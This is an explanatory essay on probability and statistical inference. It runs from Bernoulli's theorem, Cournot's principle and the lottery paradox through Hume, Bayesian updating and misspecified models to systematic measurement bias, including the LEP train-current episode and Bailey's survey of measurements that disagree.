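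Leibniz was not persuaded. He replied that a calculation of pi always gets closer to the truth the longer it continues, but more years of disease records might not. Bernoulli had little data to answer him with. He repeatedly asked Leibniz for a treatise on annuities by the Dutch statesman Johan de Witt, which contained mortality figures, but Leibniz couldn't find his copy.

Bernoulli had the stronger argument about infinity. A coin toss also depends on countless small circumstances, and the share of heads is still very stable. But he had to concede that the circumstances may change. His advice to observe again is sensible, but no one can work out from the theorem when to do it. In one of his examples, 200 of 300 men of a certain age die within ten years, and he infers that another man of that age is twice as likely to die in the next ten years as to survive them. Those results take ten years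 to collect, and they reflect the diseases and medicine of that decade. Observing 30,000 men instead of 300 would make the estimate for that decade more precise, but it wouldn't show that the next decade will be similar.

### Cournot's principle

Even when the trials are independent and the chances constant, the theorem only derives one probability from another. Suppose that "60% probable" means "happens in about 60% of a long series of trials". Then "the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the share will be near 60%" means that the share will be near 60% in about 1,000 of every 1,001 long series, and that claim is itself only very probable. To say plainly what will happen, people must at some point treat a very high probability as certainty.

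Bernoulli put numbers on the old idea of moral certainty. The term comes from Jean Gerson, a Parisian theologian who died in 1429, according to *The History of Moral Certainty as the Pre-History of Typicality* (Hubert, 2023). Gerson wanted to reassure anxious Christians that they could act with a clear conscience despite slight doubts. Bernoulli suggested that the authorities should decide whether a probability of 99/100 or 999/1000 is enough for moral certainty, so that judges would have a fixed rule.

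The French mathematician and economist Antoine Augustin Cournot gave the idea a larger role in 1843. He observed that a heavy cone could in theory balance on its tip, but with a probability so small that the event is physically impossible. He added that we can learn about the world from probability theory only because we can rule out such events. Cournot's principle, as it is now called, is the rule that an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen.

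The words "in advance" matter. Every order of a well-shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in $8 \times 10^{67}$, and each shuffle produces one of them. That is no surprise. If someone had written down the order before the shuffle, though, we would suspect a trick. In the same way, if a probability model makes an event extremely improbable and the event happens after someone has named it, Cournot's principle is a reason to reject the model. (Significance tests rely on similar reasoning.)

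The statistician Glenn Shafer distinguishes two forms of the principle in *From Cournot's Principle to Market Efficiency* (2006). In the strong form, a very improbable event will not happen on the particular trial for which we singled it out. Émile Borel, Paul Lévy and Andrei Kolmogorov, who helped build modern probability theory, accepted this form. In the weak form, which Maurice Fréchet preferred, such events happen only rarely over many trials.

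The weak form is easier to believe but less useful. Combined with Bernoulli's theorem, it implies only that long series *usually* show a share close to the true probability. Shafer argues that a scientist who has made one series of 6,500 draws needs the strong form to conclude that the share in that series is close to the true one, because the scientist has to assume that the usual thing has happened this time.

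The strong form is false, however, if taken literally. The English logician John Venn called it a common mistake to assume that a very unlikely event won't happen at all. Someone who relies on enough such predictions should expect to be wrong at some point. The strong form makes more sense as a policy that people adopt knowing it will occasionally fail.

Anyone who treats a high probability as practical certainty has to choose a threshold. In 1777 the French naturalist Georges-Louis Buffon put moral certainty at 9,999 in 10,000, reasoning that a healthy man of 56 has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying within the next day and doesn't worry about it. *On the value of annuities and reversionary payments, with numerous tables* calls any such fraction "arbitrary" and reports that the philosopher Condorcet used another method and got a very different figure. Borel regarded a probability of one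 in a million as negligible on the human scale, $10^{-15}$ on the scale of the Earth and $10^{-50}$ on the scale of the cosmos.

Counting the opportunities shows why one threshold might not do for every purpose. A person can reasonably ignore a one-in-a-million risk of some accident today. But if eight billion people each run that risk, about 8,000 of them will have the accident. Even so, this gives no reason to prefer one in a million to one in two million. (The five-sigma convention in particle physics, about one in 3.5 million, is a modern threshold of the same kind.)

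### Galvan's reformulation

In Bernoulli's urn, we can calculate the probabilities by counting pebbles. Modern probability theory allows any assignment of probabilities that satisfies Kolmogorov's 1933 axioms, and nothing in the mathematics ties an assignment to a real experiment. Galvan (2024), in *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability*, uses Cournot's principle to test whether an assignment fits an experiment.

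Galvan first defines practical certainty without mentioning probability. An event chosen beforehand is practically certain if it happens in very nearly all of many runs of the experiment. An assignment of probabilities $P$ then governs the experiment if every event whose probability reaches a given threshold below 1 is practically certain. This must also hold when any number of trials are treated as a single larger experiment, with the probabilities multiplied as for independent trials.

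Galvan uses this to prove that at most one assignment can govern an experiment. Suppose two assignments did, the first giving white a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.6. By Bernoulli's theorem, the share of white results in a long enough series would very probably be near 0.5 under the first assignment and near 0.6 under the second. Both results would then have to be practically certain. But they exclude each other, so they can't both happen in nearly all the runs.

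The proof shows that two conflicting sets of probabilities can never both meet the criterion. It doesn't show that every experiment has a set that meets it, and Galvan leaves that question open. Leibniz could say that a population with changing diseases has none. Someone must also still choose a threshold, because the definition of practical certainty keeps the vague words "very nearly all" and Galvan accepts that a test by trials will sometimes give the wrong answer.

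### The lottery paradox

In 1961 the American philosopher Henry Kyburg described a problem that arises with any threshold. Suppose we accept any statement whose probability is at least 0.999, and consider a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. The probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999, so we accept that it will lose, and we accept the same about every other ticket. If we may combine the statements we accept, we must accept that every ticket will lose. But we also accept that one ticket will win, which is a contradiction. A stricter threshold leads to the same contradiction in a bigger lottery.

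The paradox depends on three rules: accept whatever is probable enough, accept whatever follows from combining accepted statements, and never accept a contradiction. Kyburg rejected the second because small risks of error add up when we combine statements, as in Roush's example of a book with 300 claims.

Giving up that rule creates a problem, because scientists combine accepted results all the time. An astronomer may use a star's distance, its brightness and a law of optics in one calculation. But the probability that at least one of several statements is false can't exceed the sum of their separate risks. Three results that each have a 0.001 risk of error are therefore all true with a probability of at least 0.997. With a thousand such results, the risks add up to 1, so this bound no longer guarantees anything. Kyburg's reply thus allows short arguments from accepted results but requires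 people to keep track of the total risk in long ones.

Other philosophers reject the first rule, that high probability is enough for acceptance. Most of us would hesitate to say flatly before the draw that ticket 417 will lose, but afterwards we would say that it lost if we read so in a newspaper, even if newspapers misprint lottery results more than once in a thousand times. The report is connected to what happened to that ticket, while the odds are the same for every ticket, including the winner. This reply fits how people talk, but it creates a problem for statistics. Bernoulli's conclusion about a long series of draws also rests only on odds, so rejecting all such conclusions would avoid the paradox but also rule out his method.

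The lottery paradox is also an objection to Cournot's principle, since we can single out each losing ticket in advance. The mathematician Persi Diaconis and the philosopher Brian Skyrms call the principle "a remarkably persistent fallacy". In *Modernizing Cournot's Principle*, Shafer (2024) defends a revised version, suggesting that we treat most probabilities as mere forecasts and select as predictions only a few high ones that have a simple justification. The old French state lottery drew five numbers in order from ninety, which can happen in roughly five billion ways, and nobody has time to make a prediction about each one.

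Simplicity alone doesn't solve Kyburg's version, because "ticket 417 will lose" is as simple as the same statement about any other ticket, and a person could easily make all 1,000 predictions. But Shafer also proposes to test predictions by betting against them and to look at the total money staked. Suppose a critic bets one euro against each prediction at fair odds. One bet pays 1,000 euros, which looks like a strong refutation, but the critic staked 1,000 euros in total and so only broke even. The lottery's odds have therefore passed the test. If the critic had bet only on ticket 417 and won, we would have good reason to suspect that the lottery was rigged.

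### Who should set the threshold

We can also avoid the paradox by accepting nothing and reporting only probabilities. We can then say that each ticket has a 0.001 chance of winning and that some ticket is certain to win, without contradiction. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had already recommended this policy to scientists in 1956, in reply to Richard Rudner's 1953 argument that scientists can't do their work without making value judgements.

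Rudner argues that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so they have to decide when it is strong enough. This depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should demand much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of some poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

A simple calculation makes this precise. Let $p$ be the probability that the drug is safe, $A$ the cost of accepting it if it is dangerous, and $R$ the cost of rejecting it if it is safe. Accepting has the lower expected cost when

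$$(1-p)\,A < p\,R, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{A}{A+R}$$

The threshold is 0.9 if the first mistake is nine times as bad as the second, and Bernoulli's 0.999 if it is 999 times as bad. Greater certainty also requires more evidence. By the normal approximation, raising the odds in Bernoulli's example from 1,000 to 1 to 10,000 to 1 takes about 2,600 more draws. That is little trouble with pebbles but a serious burden if each draw is a patient in a trial.

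Jeffrey accepted that decisions depend on how serious the possible errors are, but denied that scientists have to make those decisions. The same hypothesis may serve many purposes. A batch of polio vaccine, for example, needs stronger evidence of purity if it is meant for children than if it is meant for animals. A scientist who doesn't know all the uses can't choose one threshold that suits them all. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should report the hypothesis's probability, and each user can then apply a threshold that fits the consequences of error.

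Rudner had anticipated the reply that scientists only report probabilities and don't accept hypotheses. He argued that to report a probability of 0.98, a scientist must accept the hypothesis that the probability is 0.98, which raises the same problem again. Jeffrey could answer that being 98% confident of something is different from accepting a hypothesis about one's own confidence, just as a person can be fairly sure it will rain without holding any theory about how sure they are.

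That answer deals with Rudner's regress, but scientists also make yes-or-no decisions before they have any probability to report. They decide whether to count a doubtful observation, whether to treat the trials as independent, and when to stop. In 2000 the philosopher Heather Douglas illustrated this with studies of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and disagreed about how many showed tumours. Regulators are more likely to restrict a harmless dose if pathologists count the borderline slides as tumours, and more likely to permit a dangerous one if they don't. Jeffrey's policy could help somewhat here too. If the pathologists reported how confident they were about each slide, regulators could apply their own threshold, which they can't do when they see only the final tumour count.

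## Induction and Bayesian confidence

To follow Jeffrey's advice and report probabilities, scientists must work out how probable a hypothesis is after seeing the data. Bayes's theorem is the standard way to do this, but it needs assumptions that link observed cases to unobserved ones. In 1739 David Hume argued that no reasoning can justify such a link.

### Hume's argument

All the ordinary bread we have eaten so far has nourished us, so we expect the next loaf to nourish us too. Hume agreed that everyone makes such inferences. He wanted to know what reasoning, if any, leads from the loaves we have eaten to the one we haven't. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, sets out his argument premise by premise. Slightly simplified, it runs:

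1. The inference takes for granted that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Philosophers call this the uniformity principle.
2. Only two kinds of argument could support the principle: demonstrative arguments, which use reason alone, and probable arguments, which use experience.
3. A demonstrative argument can establish only what nobody can deny without contradiction. But we can suppose without contradiction that nature will change and the next loaf will poison us, so no demonstrative argument supports the principle.
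4. A probable argument applies past experience to new cases, so it already assumes the principle. Using it to support the principle would be circular.
5. Therefore no argument supports the principle, and no reasoning leads from the past loaves to the next one.

It is tempting to reply that induction has worked well for centuries. But to conclude that it will work tomorrow, we have to assume that tomorrow will resemble the past, and that is the circle in step 4. (The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce tried a different defence, that induction corrects its own errors if people persist with it.)

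To conclude from step 5 that the inference is unjustified, Henderson needs the further premise that an inference without such reasoning behind it has no justification. Some commentators think Hume never drew this conclusion. He explained our expectations as the effect of habit and thought nobody could stop having them.

Norton rejects step 1. Gelman and Shalizi (2010) agree with him in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* and repeat his example of bismuth. A chemist can infer the metal's melting point from very few samples because samples of an element share their physical properties. The inference doesn't require nature in general to be uniform. This helps to explain why a few samples are enough for bismuth, when thousands of white swans were not enough to show that all swans are white. But chemists learned from experience that samples of an element are alike, so Hume's question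 applies to that generalization too.

Step 3 leaves a gap, because reason alone might still show that the next loaf will *probably* nourish us. In 1947 the American philosopher Donald Williams argued from Bernoulli's theorem that most large samples resemble the population they come from, so the sample we have probably does too. Critics reply that this holds only if every possible sample was equally likely to be ours, but our sample could not have included future loaves. Williams's defenders say we may apply the argument as long as we have no reason to think our sample is unusual.

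### Bayes's theorem

Thomas Bayes, an English minister and mathematician, may have been answering Hume. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, points out that Bayes proved one of his results in a notebook between July 1746 and December 1749, and that Hume restated the problem of induction in a book of 1748. The dates suggest a connection but don't prove one. Bayes died in 1761, and his friend Richard Price then published the work.

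For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$, the theorem is

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

$P(H)$ is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence arrives, and $P(H \mid E)$ is the posterior, its probability afterwards. $P(E \mid H)$, the likelihood, is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. $P(E)$ is the average likelihood across all the hypotheses under consideration, weighted by their priors.

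The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) has an example about a student who claims to taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. She gets five cups out of five right. Suppose that she is either guessing, with a 1/2 chance of being right each time, or has a skill that raises the chance to 3/4, and that guessing is twice as probable beforehand. Then

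$$P(\text{skill} \mid \text{5 right}) = \frac{(3/4)^5 \times 1/3}{(3/4)^5 \times 1/3 + (1/2)^5 \times 2/3} \approx 0.79$$

A more sceptical person, who gave the skill a prior of 1%, would end at about 7% after the same five cups.

The theorem follows from the rules of probability, so nobody disputes the arithmetic, but people do dispute the model (here, two fixed chances and independent cups) and the prior, both of which a Bayesian has to supply.

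### The rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied this method to the simplest kind of induction, in which a trial has succeeded every time so far. Let $\theta$ be the unknown chance of success, the same in every trial. Laplace treated all values of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 as equally probable beforehand, which statisticians call a uniform prior. For a given $\theta$, the probability of $n$ successes in a row is $\theta^n$. Averaged over all the values, it is

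$$\int_0^1 \theta^n \, d\theta = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

Likewise, $n+m$ successes in a row have probability $1/(n+m+1)$. Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that, after $n$ successes, the next $m$ trials will all succeed:

$$P(m \text{ more successes} \mid n \text{ successes}) = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

For a single further trial this is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, Laplace's rule of succession, which is for someone who knows nothing except the count of past successes. Laplace took recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and calculated odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise tomorrow. People have ridiculed this calculation ever since, but as Zabell notes, Laplace immediately added that the odds are far higher for anyone who understands what causes day and night.

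The rule gives much lower probabilities to general laws. After 1,000 successes, the next trial will succeed with a probability of 99.9%, but the next 1,000 will all succeed with a probability of only 1,001/2,001, or about one half. As the number of further trials $m$ grows, the probability that they all succeed falls towards 0. So a person who starts with a uniform prior can never come to believe that the trial always succeeds, however many successes they see. In 1918 the English philosopher C. D. Broad showed that the same problem arises with finite populations. If the first 1,000 balls drawn from an urn of a million are black, the probability that all million are black is about 0.1%.

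Probability can be spread evenly over different sets of possibilities, so a uniform prior is not a neutral way to represent ignorance. For two draws from an urn of black and white balls, Laplace's prior makes zero, one and two white balls equally probable. After one white ball, the next is then white with probability 2/3. Another uniform prior makes the four possible sequences (white-white, white-black, black-white and black-black) equally probable, and the second ball is then white with probability 1/2 whatever the first one was. Someone who used this kind of prior for longer sequences would learn nothing about the next ball from a million white balls in a row.

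Laplace's model also assumes that the order of the results doesn't matter, so a success followed by a failure is as probable as a failure followed by a success. Statisticians call this exchangeability, and Henderson describes it as a natural way to formalise Hume's assumption that the future resembles the past. Bayesian reasoning therefore still relies on the assumption Hume questioned, but people can write it down, vary it and calculate what follows.

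### A prior for exact laws

The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys complained that Laplace's low probabilities for long runs did "not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's". In 1921 he and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch argued that an exact law should have a positive prior of its own. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) reports that the biologist J. B. S. Haldane was the first to turn this idea into a specific rule, in 1932, and that Jeffreys published a similar one a year later.

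In the simplest version, the law "every trial succeeds" gets a prior of one half, and the other half is spread uniformly over $\theta$ as before. The law gives $n$ successes a probability of 1, and the alternative gives them $1/(n+1)$. By Bayes's theorem,

$$P(\text{law} \mid n \text{ successes}) = \frac{\tfrac12}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac{1}{n+1}} = \frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

This is the same fraction as in Laplace's rule, but it is now the probability that the trial will always succeed. It is about 99.9% after 1,000 successes, never reaches 1, and falls to 0 after a single failure. After 1,000 successes, the probability that the next 1,000 trials will all succeed is 99.95%, compared with about one half under Laplace's rule.

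The result depends heavily on the prior. If the law's prior probability is one in a million instead of one half, 1,000 successes raise it only to about one in a thousand, and reaching even odds takes about a million successes. Jeffreys himself used different priors. His 1933 rule gives a third each to "all", "none" and "something in between". His later book, *Theory of Probability*, gives "all" and "none" together an adjustable share, $2k$, as *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) explains. No principle of logic fixes $k$. Jeffreys's remedy therefore shows how people who already give laws a substantial prior probability can become confident in one, but it doesn't oblige anyone else to start with such a prior.

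### Cromwell's rule

Bayes's theorem multiplies a hypothesis's prior probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a hypothesis that starts at 0 stays at 0 whatever the evidence. Roush's point about a probability of 1 holds for the same reason, since all the alternatives to such a claim start at 0. The British statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised people to reserve 0 and 1 for matters of pure logic. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

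Laplace's uniform prior breaks the rule because it gives the exact law $\theta = 1$ a probability of 0, as it does every other single value. This does little harm if the aim is only to estimate $\theta$, because every interval around a value such as 0.6 still has a positive probability and the posterior can concentrate there. Ruling out a whole range does more harm. Someone who is certain that a coin favours heads, and then sees it land tails 70% of the time, will become more and more convinced that $\theta$ is just above one half.

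Nobody can obey the rule completely when there is a continuous range of hypotheses, because at most countably many of them (no more than there are whole numbers) can have positive probability. The rest must have probability 0.

### Convergence to the truth

Bayesians often answer the charge that priors are arbitrary by saying that enough data will make the prior irrelevant. Suppose one person starts with a uniform prior for a coin and another strongly expects it to be fair, with a prior worth 100 imaginary tosses, half of them heads. After 6 heads in 10 tosses, the first person gives the next toss a 58% chance of heads and the second gives it 51%. After 6,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, the first gives it 60.0% and the second 59.9%.

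Joseph Doob proved a general theorem of this kind. In the version given in *Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2021), a Bayesian's probability for a hypothesis converges to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false, except on a set of data sequences that has probability 0. But that probability is calculated from the Bayesian's own prior. Someone who starts out certain that a fair coin lands heads a third of the time also assigns probability 0 to failing to converge on the truth, yet will never discover that the coin is fair.

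An outside guarantee requires a prior that is spread widely enough. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot, 2013) reports theorems that David Freedman proved in 1963. If a process has finitely many possible outcomes, like a coin toss or a die roll, a prior that gives some probability to every region of hypotheses will lead to the true chances with probability 1. If the number of possible outcomes is infinite, such a prior may fail. Freedman constructed priors that include the truth among their possibilities but make a person ever more confident in a particular falsehood.

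Belot's own objection concerns a harder problem. A Bayesian sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and wants to know whether it eventually settles into a repeating pattern. Any finite stretch of digits is compatible with both answers. Suppose the Bayesian is open-minded, meaning that whatever digits have appeared so far, some continuation would bring the probability of "yes" to at least one half and another would bring it below one half. An adversary can then show digits from a repeating sequence until the Bayesian leans towards "yes", switch to a non-repeating continuation until the Bayesian leans towards "no", and keep alternating forever.

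Belot proves that, in a topological sense of "most", most sequences have this effect on an open-minded Bayesian. Other methods that never make up their minds for good fail in the same way, so he doesn't blame Bayesians for failing. His complaint is that they must give failure a probability of 0 even when they know all this, so a modest doubt about their own success counts as irrational. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.)

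One reply is that Belot uses "most" in a topological sense, not a probabilistic one, as *Pride and Probability* (2024) emphasises, and the two senses can disagree completely. When someone tosses a fair coin forever, the share of heads settles at one half with probability 1, but in the topological sense most sequences never settle at any share. A scientist who expects the share to settle has little reason to worry about those sequences. Another reply, from *Bayesian Humility* (2022), is to give up countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many separate possibilities must add up to the probability that one of them happens. Bayesians who drop this rule can doubt that they will converge.

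*Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2022) gives the most useful reply for working scientists. It largely resolves the problem by considering large but finite numbers of observations, which are all scientists ever have. But for the same reason, a guarantee about the infinite limit is of little use on its own, since it doesn't specify how many observations will be enough.

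### When every hypothesis is false

These guarantees also require the truth to be among the hypotheses. If none of the hypotheses in a statistical model is true, the model is misspecified, and Bayesian updating can produce great confidence in a false hypothesis.

Suppose that a statistician believes a coin lands heads with probability 0.4 or 0.7 and considers no other value. The coin is in fact fair, and it lands heads 100 times in 200 tosses. The likelihoods of the two hypotheses are in the ratio

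$$\frac{0.4^{100} \times 0.6^{100}}{0.7^{100} \times 0.3^{100}} = \left(\frac{0.24}{0.21}\right)^{100} \approx 630{,}000$$

If the statistician began with even odds, the posterior probability for the 0.4 hypothesis is now 99.9998%. The data are about 59 times more probable under a fair coin than under the 0.4 hypothesis, but the statistician didn't include a fair coin among the hypotheses. With 400 tosses, half of them heads, the odds for 0.4 would be about 400 billion to 1.

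The general result, which Gelman and Shalizi set out, uses a measure of how badly a hypothesis predicts the data on average, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a fair coin and a hypothesis that gives heads a probability of $h$, it is

$$d(h) = -\tfrac12 \ln\bigl(4h(1-h)\bigr)$$

which is 0.020 for $h = 0.4$ and 0.087 for $h = 0.7$. After $n$ tosses, the odds for the better hypothesis are roughly $e^{n \times \text{difference}}$, so the posterior soon concentrates on whichever available hypothesis has the smallest divergence. That hypothesis may still be a poor guide to the quantity the scientist cares about.

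If two false hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle on either. When a statistician tosses a fair coin and must choose between 0.4 and 0.6 as the probability of heads, the odds for 0.6 are 1.5 raised to the power of heads minus tails. In 10,000 tosses, an excess of 100 heads is ordinary and gives odds of about $4 \times 10^{17}$ to 1 for 0.6. A later excess of tails will make the statistician just as sure of 0.4.

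In 1994 the statisticians José Bernardo and Adrian Smith called a problem M-closed if one of the models under consideration is true, and M-open if none is and nobody can write down the true one. Bernoulli's urn is M-closed, because the share of white pebbles must lie between 0 and 1 and the draws are independent. A study of why people vote as they do is M-open. According to *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, a Bayesian in an M-open problem may stay wrong forever, and the standard theory has no procedure for adding a new hypothesis once the data start to arrive.

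Adding "none of the above" to the list doesn't solve the problem. To apply Bayes's theorem, the statistician would need to know how probable 100 heads are if none of the listed hypotheses is true, and that depends on what the unlisted hypotheses are. Gelman and Shalizi warn that including such a catch-all can change the posterior substantially.

### Checking a model from outside

Gelman and Shalizi conclude that statisticians should use Bayes's theorem to fit a model and then test the whole model, prior included, against the data. To test it, statisticians simulate many data sets from the fitted model and check whether the real data look like them. In the coin example, nearly all the simulations would use a coin with a 0.4 chance of heads. They would average 80 heads in 200 tosses, and only about one in 380 would reach 100 or more. That is a good reason to doubt both hypotheses, even though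 the odds favor one over the other by 630,000 to 1.

Gelman and colleagues used such a check in a study of American voters. Their first model allowed some states to be more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state. When they plotted the model against the survey data, it didn't fit. They then let the effect of income vary by state and found that the gap between rich and poor voters was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true.

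Many Bayesians object that such checks are unnecessary because anyone willing to consider another model should have given it a prior at the start. Gelman and Shalizi answer that nobody can list every model that might be right, and that in social science all the models in use are false. With enough data, any of them will fail some test. They therefore use checks to find out *how* a model fails and whether the failure affects the conclusions they want to draw.

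Passing a check is good evidence only if the check would probably have caught the error. For example, simulations from the 0.4 coin would pass a test of whether successive tosses are independent, but the statistician would learn nothing about whether the chance of heads was wrong.

Some errors leave no trace in the data. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, retells a story that goes back to Bertrand Russell, about a turkey that is fed every morning. After 300 mornings, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 301/302 that it will be fed on the next, and no check against those 300 mornings would reveal a problem. But the next morning is the day before a holiday, and the farmer plans to kill the turkey for it. Leaving the farmer's plans out of the model does not widen its margin of error.

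## Repeated measurement and hidden bias

The turkey in Russell's story could not have learned about the farmer's plans by counting more breakfasts. In the same way, a technician who keeps weighing the same object cannot discover from those readings that the balance always reads too heavy.

### What averaging removes

Suppose that each reading equals the true value plus a bias $b$, which is the same every time, plus a random error with standard deviation $s$. The average of $n$ independent readings is then wrong by $b$ plus the average of the random errors. That second part is as likely to be positive as negative, and its square is $s^2/n$ on average. The typical size of the total error, called the root-mean-square error, is therefore

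$$\text{root-mean-square error} = \sqrt{b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}}$$

As $n$ grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the first stays where it is. For $s = 10$ and $b = 1$, and an observer who knows $s$ but not $b$, the results are:

| Readings | 95% interval | Root-mean-square error | Share of intervals that contain the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±19.6 | 10.05 | 95% |
| 100 | ±1.96 | 1.41 | 83% |
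| 1,000 | ±0.62 | 1.05 | 11% |
| 10,000 | ±0.20 | 1.005 | practically none |

With one reading, the interval is so wide that the bias hardly matters. With 10,000 readings, the observer reports a margin of 0.2 around a value that is wrong by about 1. The extra readings narrow the interval but don't remove the bias, so the interval is much less likely to contain the true value.

The two terms are equal when $n = (s/b)^2$, here 100 readings. Beyond that point it usually pays to work on the bias. Another 9,900 readings reduce the total error from 1.41 to 1.005, but halving the bias reduces it to 1.12 with the original 100. (The same arithmetic applies to a survey that keeps missing the same kind of person, however many people answer it.)

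Some errors are partly random and partly shared between readings. Weather can cause such errors in experiments that measure the pull of gravity between metal weights. *Atmospheric Newtonian noise in torsion-balance measurements of the gravitational constant G* (2026) explains that random thermal motion averages out, but that moving air masses also pull on the weights, and that this pull cannot be shielded and may change slowly. If a disturbance lasts all day, a thousand readings from that day share it, so they are closer to one independent reading than to a thousand.

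More data can reduce a bias if they are of a different kind. The technician can weigh a standard mass many times, find out how far off the balance is, and subtract the difference, but only if somebody suspects the error. In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) distinguishes such calibration errors from errors in the model of the measurement or in the theory used to interpret it, which further readings can't make arbitrarily small. For example, physicists have to apply more than 20 theoretical corrections to get the proton's radius from one kind of exotic hydrogen, and a mistake in one of them would remain even if the measurement were perfect.

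### Trains and the mass of the Z boson

Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, measured the mass of the Z boson in 1993 and 1995 with a bias that nobody suspected. The Z boson is a particle that carries the weak nuclear force. CERN's LEP collider sent electrons and positrons in opposite directions around a 27-kilometre ring and made them collide, and the physicists varied the energy of the beams and recorded how often Z bosons appeared. The four experiments on the ring recorded so many collisions that the random error in the combined mass was only about 1.3 MeV out of 91,200, according to *Calibration of centre-of-mass energies at LEP1 for precise measurements of Z properties* (Assmann, Böge and colleagues, 1998). (An MeV is a million electronvolts, a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass.) But all four experiments used the same beams, so combining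 their results couldn't remove an error in the beam energy.

The physicists could measure that energy to within 0.2 MeV, but not while the beams were colliding. They measured it a few times a week, usually at the end of a run, and relied on a model of the ring's magnets for the hours in between. The model already accounted for temperature, the tides the Moon raises in solid ground, rainfall, and the level of Lake Geneva. In 1993 they monitored the magnetic field only in a reference magnet in a building on the surface.

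In 1995 they also put probes into two of the magnets in the tunnel. *The Influence of Train Leakage Currents on the LEP Dipole Field* (Bravin, Brun and colleagues, 1997) reports that the field fluctuated all day and became quiet between midnight and 4:30 a.m. The field also crept upwards during a run, a rise that the reference magnet had barely registered. The team offered a bottle of champagne for an explanation, and a Mr Fleury of the Geneva utility company won it by suggesting that trains were the cause.

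The French railway line out of Geneva ran on direct current, which is supposed to return to the power station through the rails. Up to a quarter of it leaked into the ground, and some of that flowed along LEP's metal beam pipe, which offered an easier path. Wenninger (2017) puts the current on the pipe at about one ampere. On 13 November 1995 the team recorded simultaneous spikes in the rail voltage, the beam pipe voltage and the magnetic field when the 16:50 express left for Paris. They later replayed the recorded current through the beam pipe of a test magnet in the laboratory, and the magnet's field changed in the same way.

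The spikes were brief, but their effects did not average out, because the iron in the magnets retained some of the added magnetization. After a spike larger than the earlier ones, the field settled at a slightly higher level than before, and over a typical ten-hour run this raised the beam energy by a few MeV. Since the physicists calibrated at the end of runs, they would have tended to overestimate the energy at which most of the collisions had taken place. Recording ten times as many collisions would not have reduced this error. Assmann and colleagues revised the energies for 1993 and 1994 after the discovery.

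### How often measurements disagree

Nobody can count undiscovered biases directly, but they should make independent measurements of the same quantity disagree more than expected from their stated uncertainties. To see how often this happens, Bailey collected about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, with at least five measurements of each. The medical data came from reviews of clinical trials, and the nuclear and particle data from standard physics compilations. A fourth group came from comparisons in which many laboratories measured the same thing, such as a mass standard or the age of an archaeological sample, without knowing the expected answer or each other's results.

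For every pair of measurements $x_1$ and $x_2$ of the same quantity, with standard uncertainties $u_1$ and $u_2$, Bailey calculated the normalised difference

$$z = \frac{|x_1 - x_2|}{\sqrt{u_1^2 + u_2^2}}$$

A standard uncertainty combines the standard error with the scientists' own allowance for systematic errors. If one laboratory reports 80 ± 3 and another 100 ± 4, then $z = 20/5 = 4$. If the errors are independent and normally distributed and the uncertainties are right, $z$ should exceed 2 in about 5% of pairs and 5 in about 6 pairs in 10 million. Bailey found the following percentages:

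| Data | $z > 1$ | $z > 2$ | $z > 3$ | $z > 5$ | $z > 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory comparisons | 58 | 35 | 23 | 12 | 4.2 |
| Nuclear physics | 38 | 16 | 8.2 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| Particle physics | 41 | 16 | 7.5 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Medicine | 47 | 18 | 7.4 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Normal curve | 32 | 4.6 | 0.27 | 0.00006 | practically 0 |

Small disagreements are only somewhat more common than the normal curve predicts, so scientists judge the size of their typical errors fairly well. But large disagreements are far more common than predicted. In the laboratory comparisons, disagreements beyond five standard uncertainties occurred about 200,000 times as often as the curve predicts.

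Laboratories' quoting uncertainties that are too small by some fixed factor doesn't explain the pattern of disagreement between them. That factor would have to be about 3.2 to put 12% of the laboratory comparisons beyond 5 sigma. But then 76% of pairs would lie beyond 1 sigma and only 0.2% beyond 10 sigma, whereas Bailey found 58% and 4.2%. Selective publication doesn't explain the pattern either, since journals would have to reject millions of studies for every false five-sigma result they printed.

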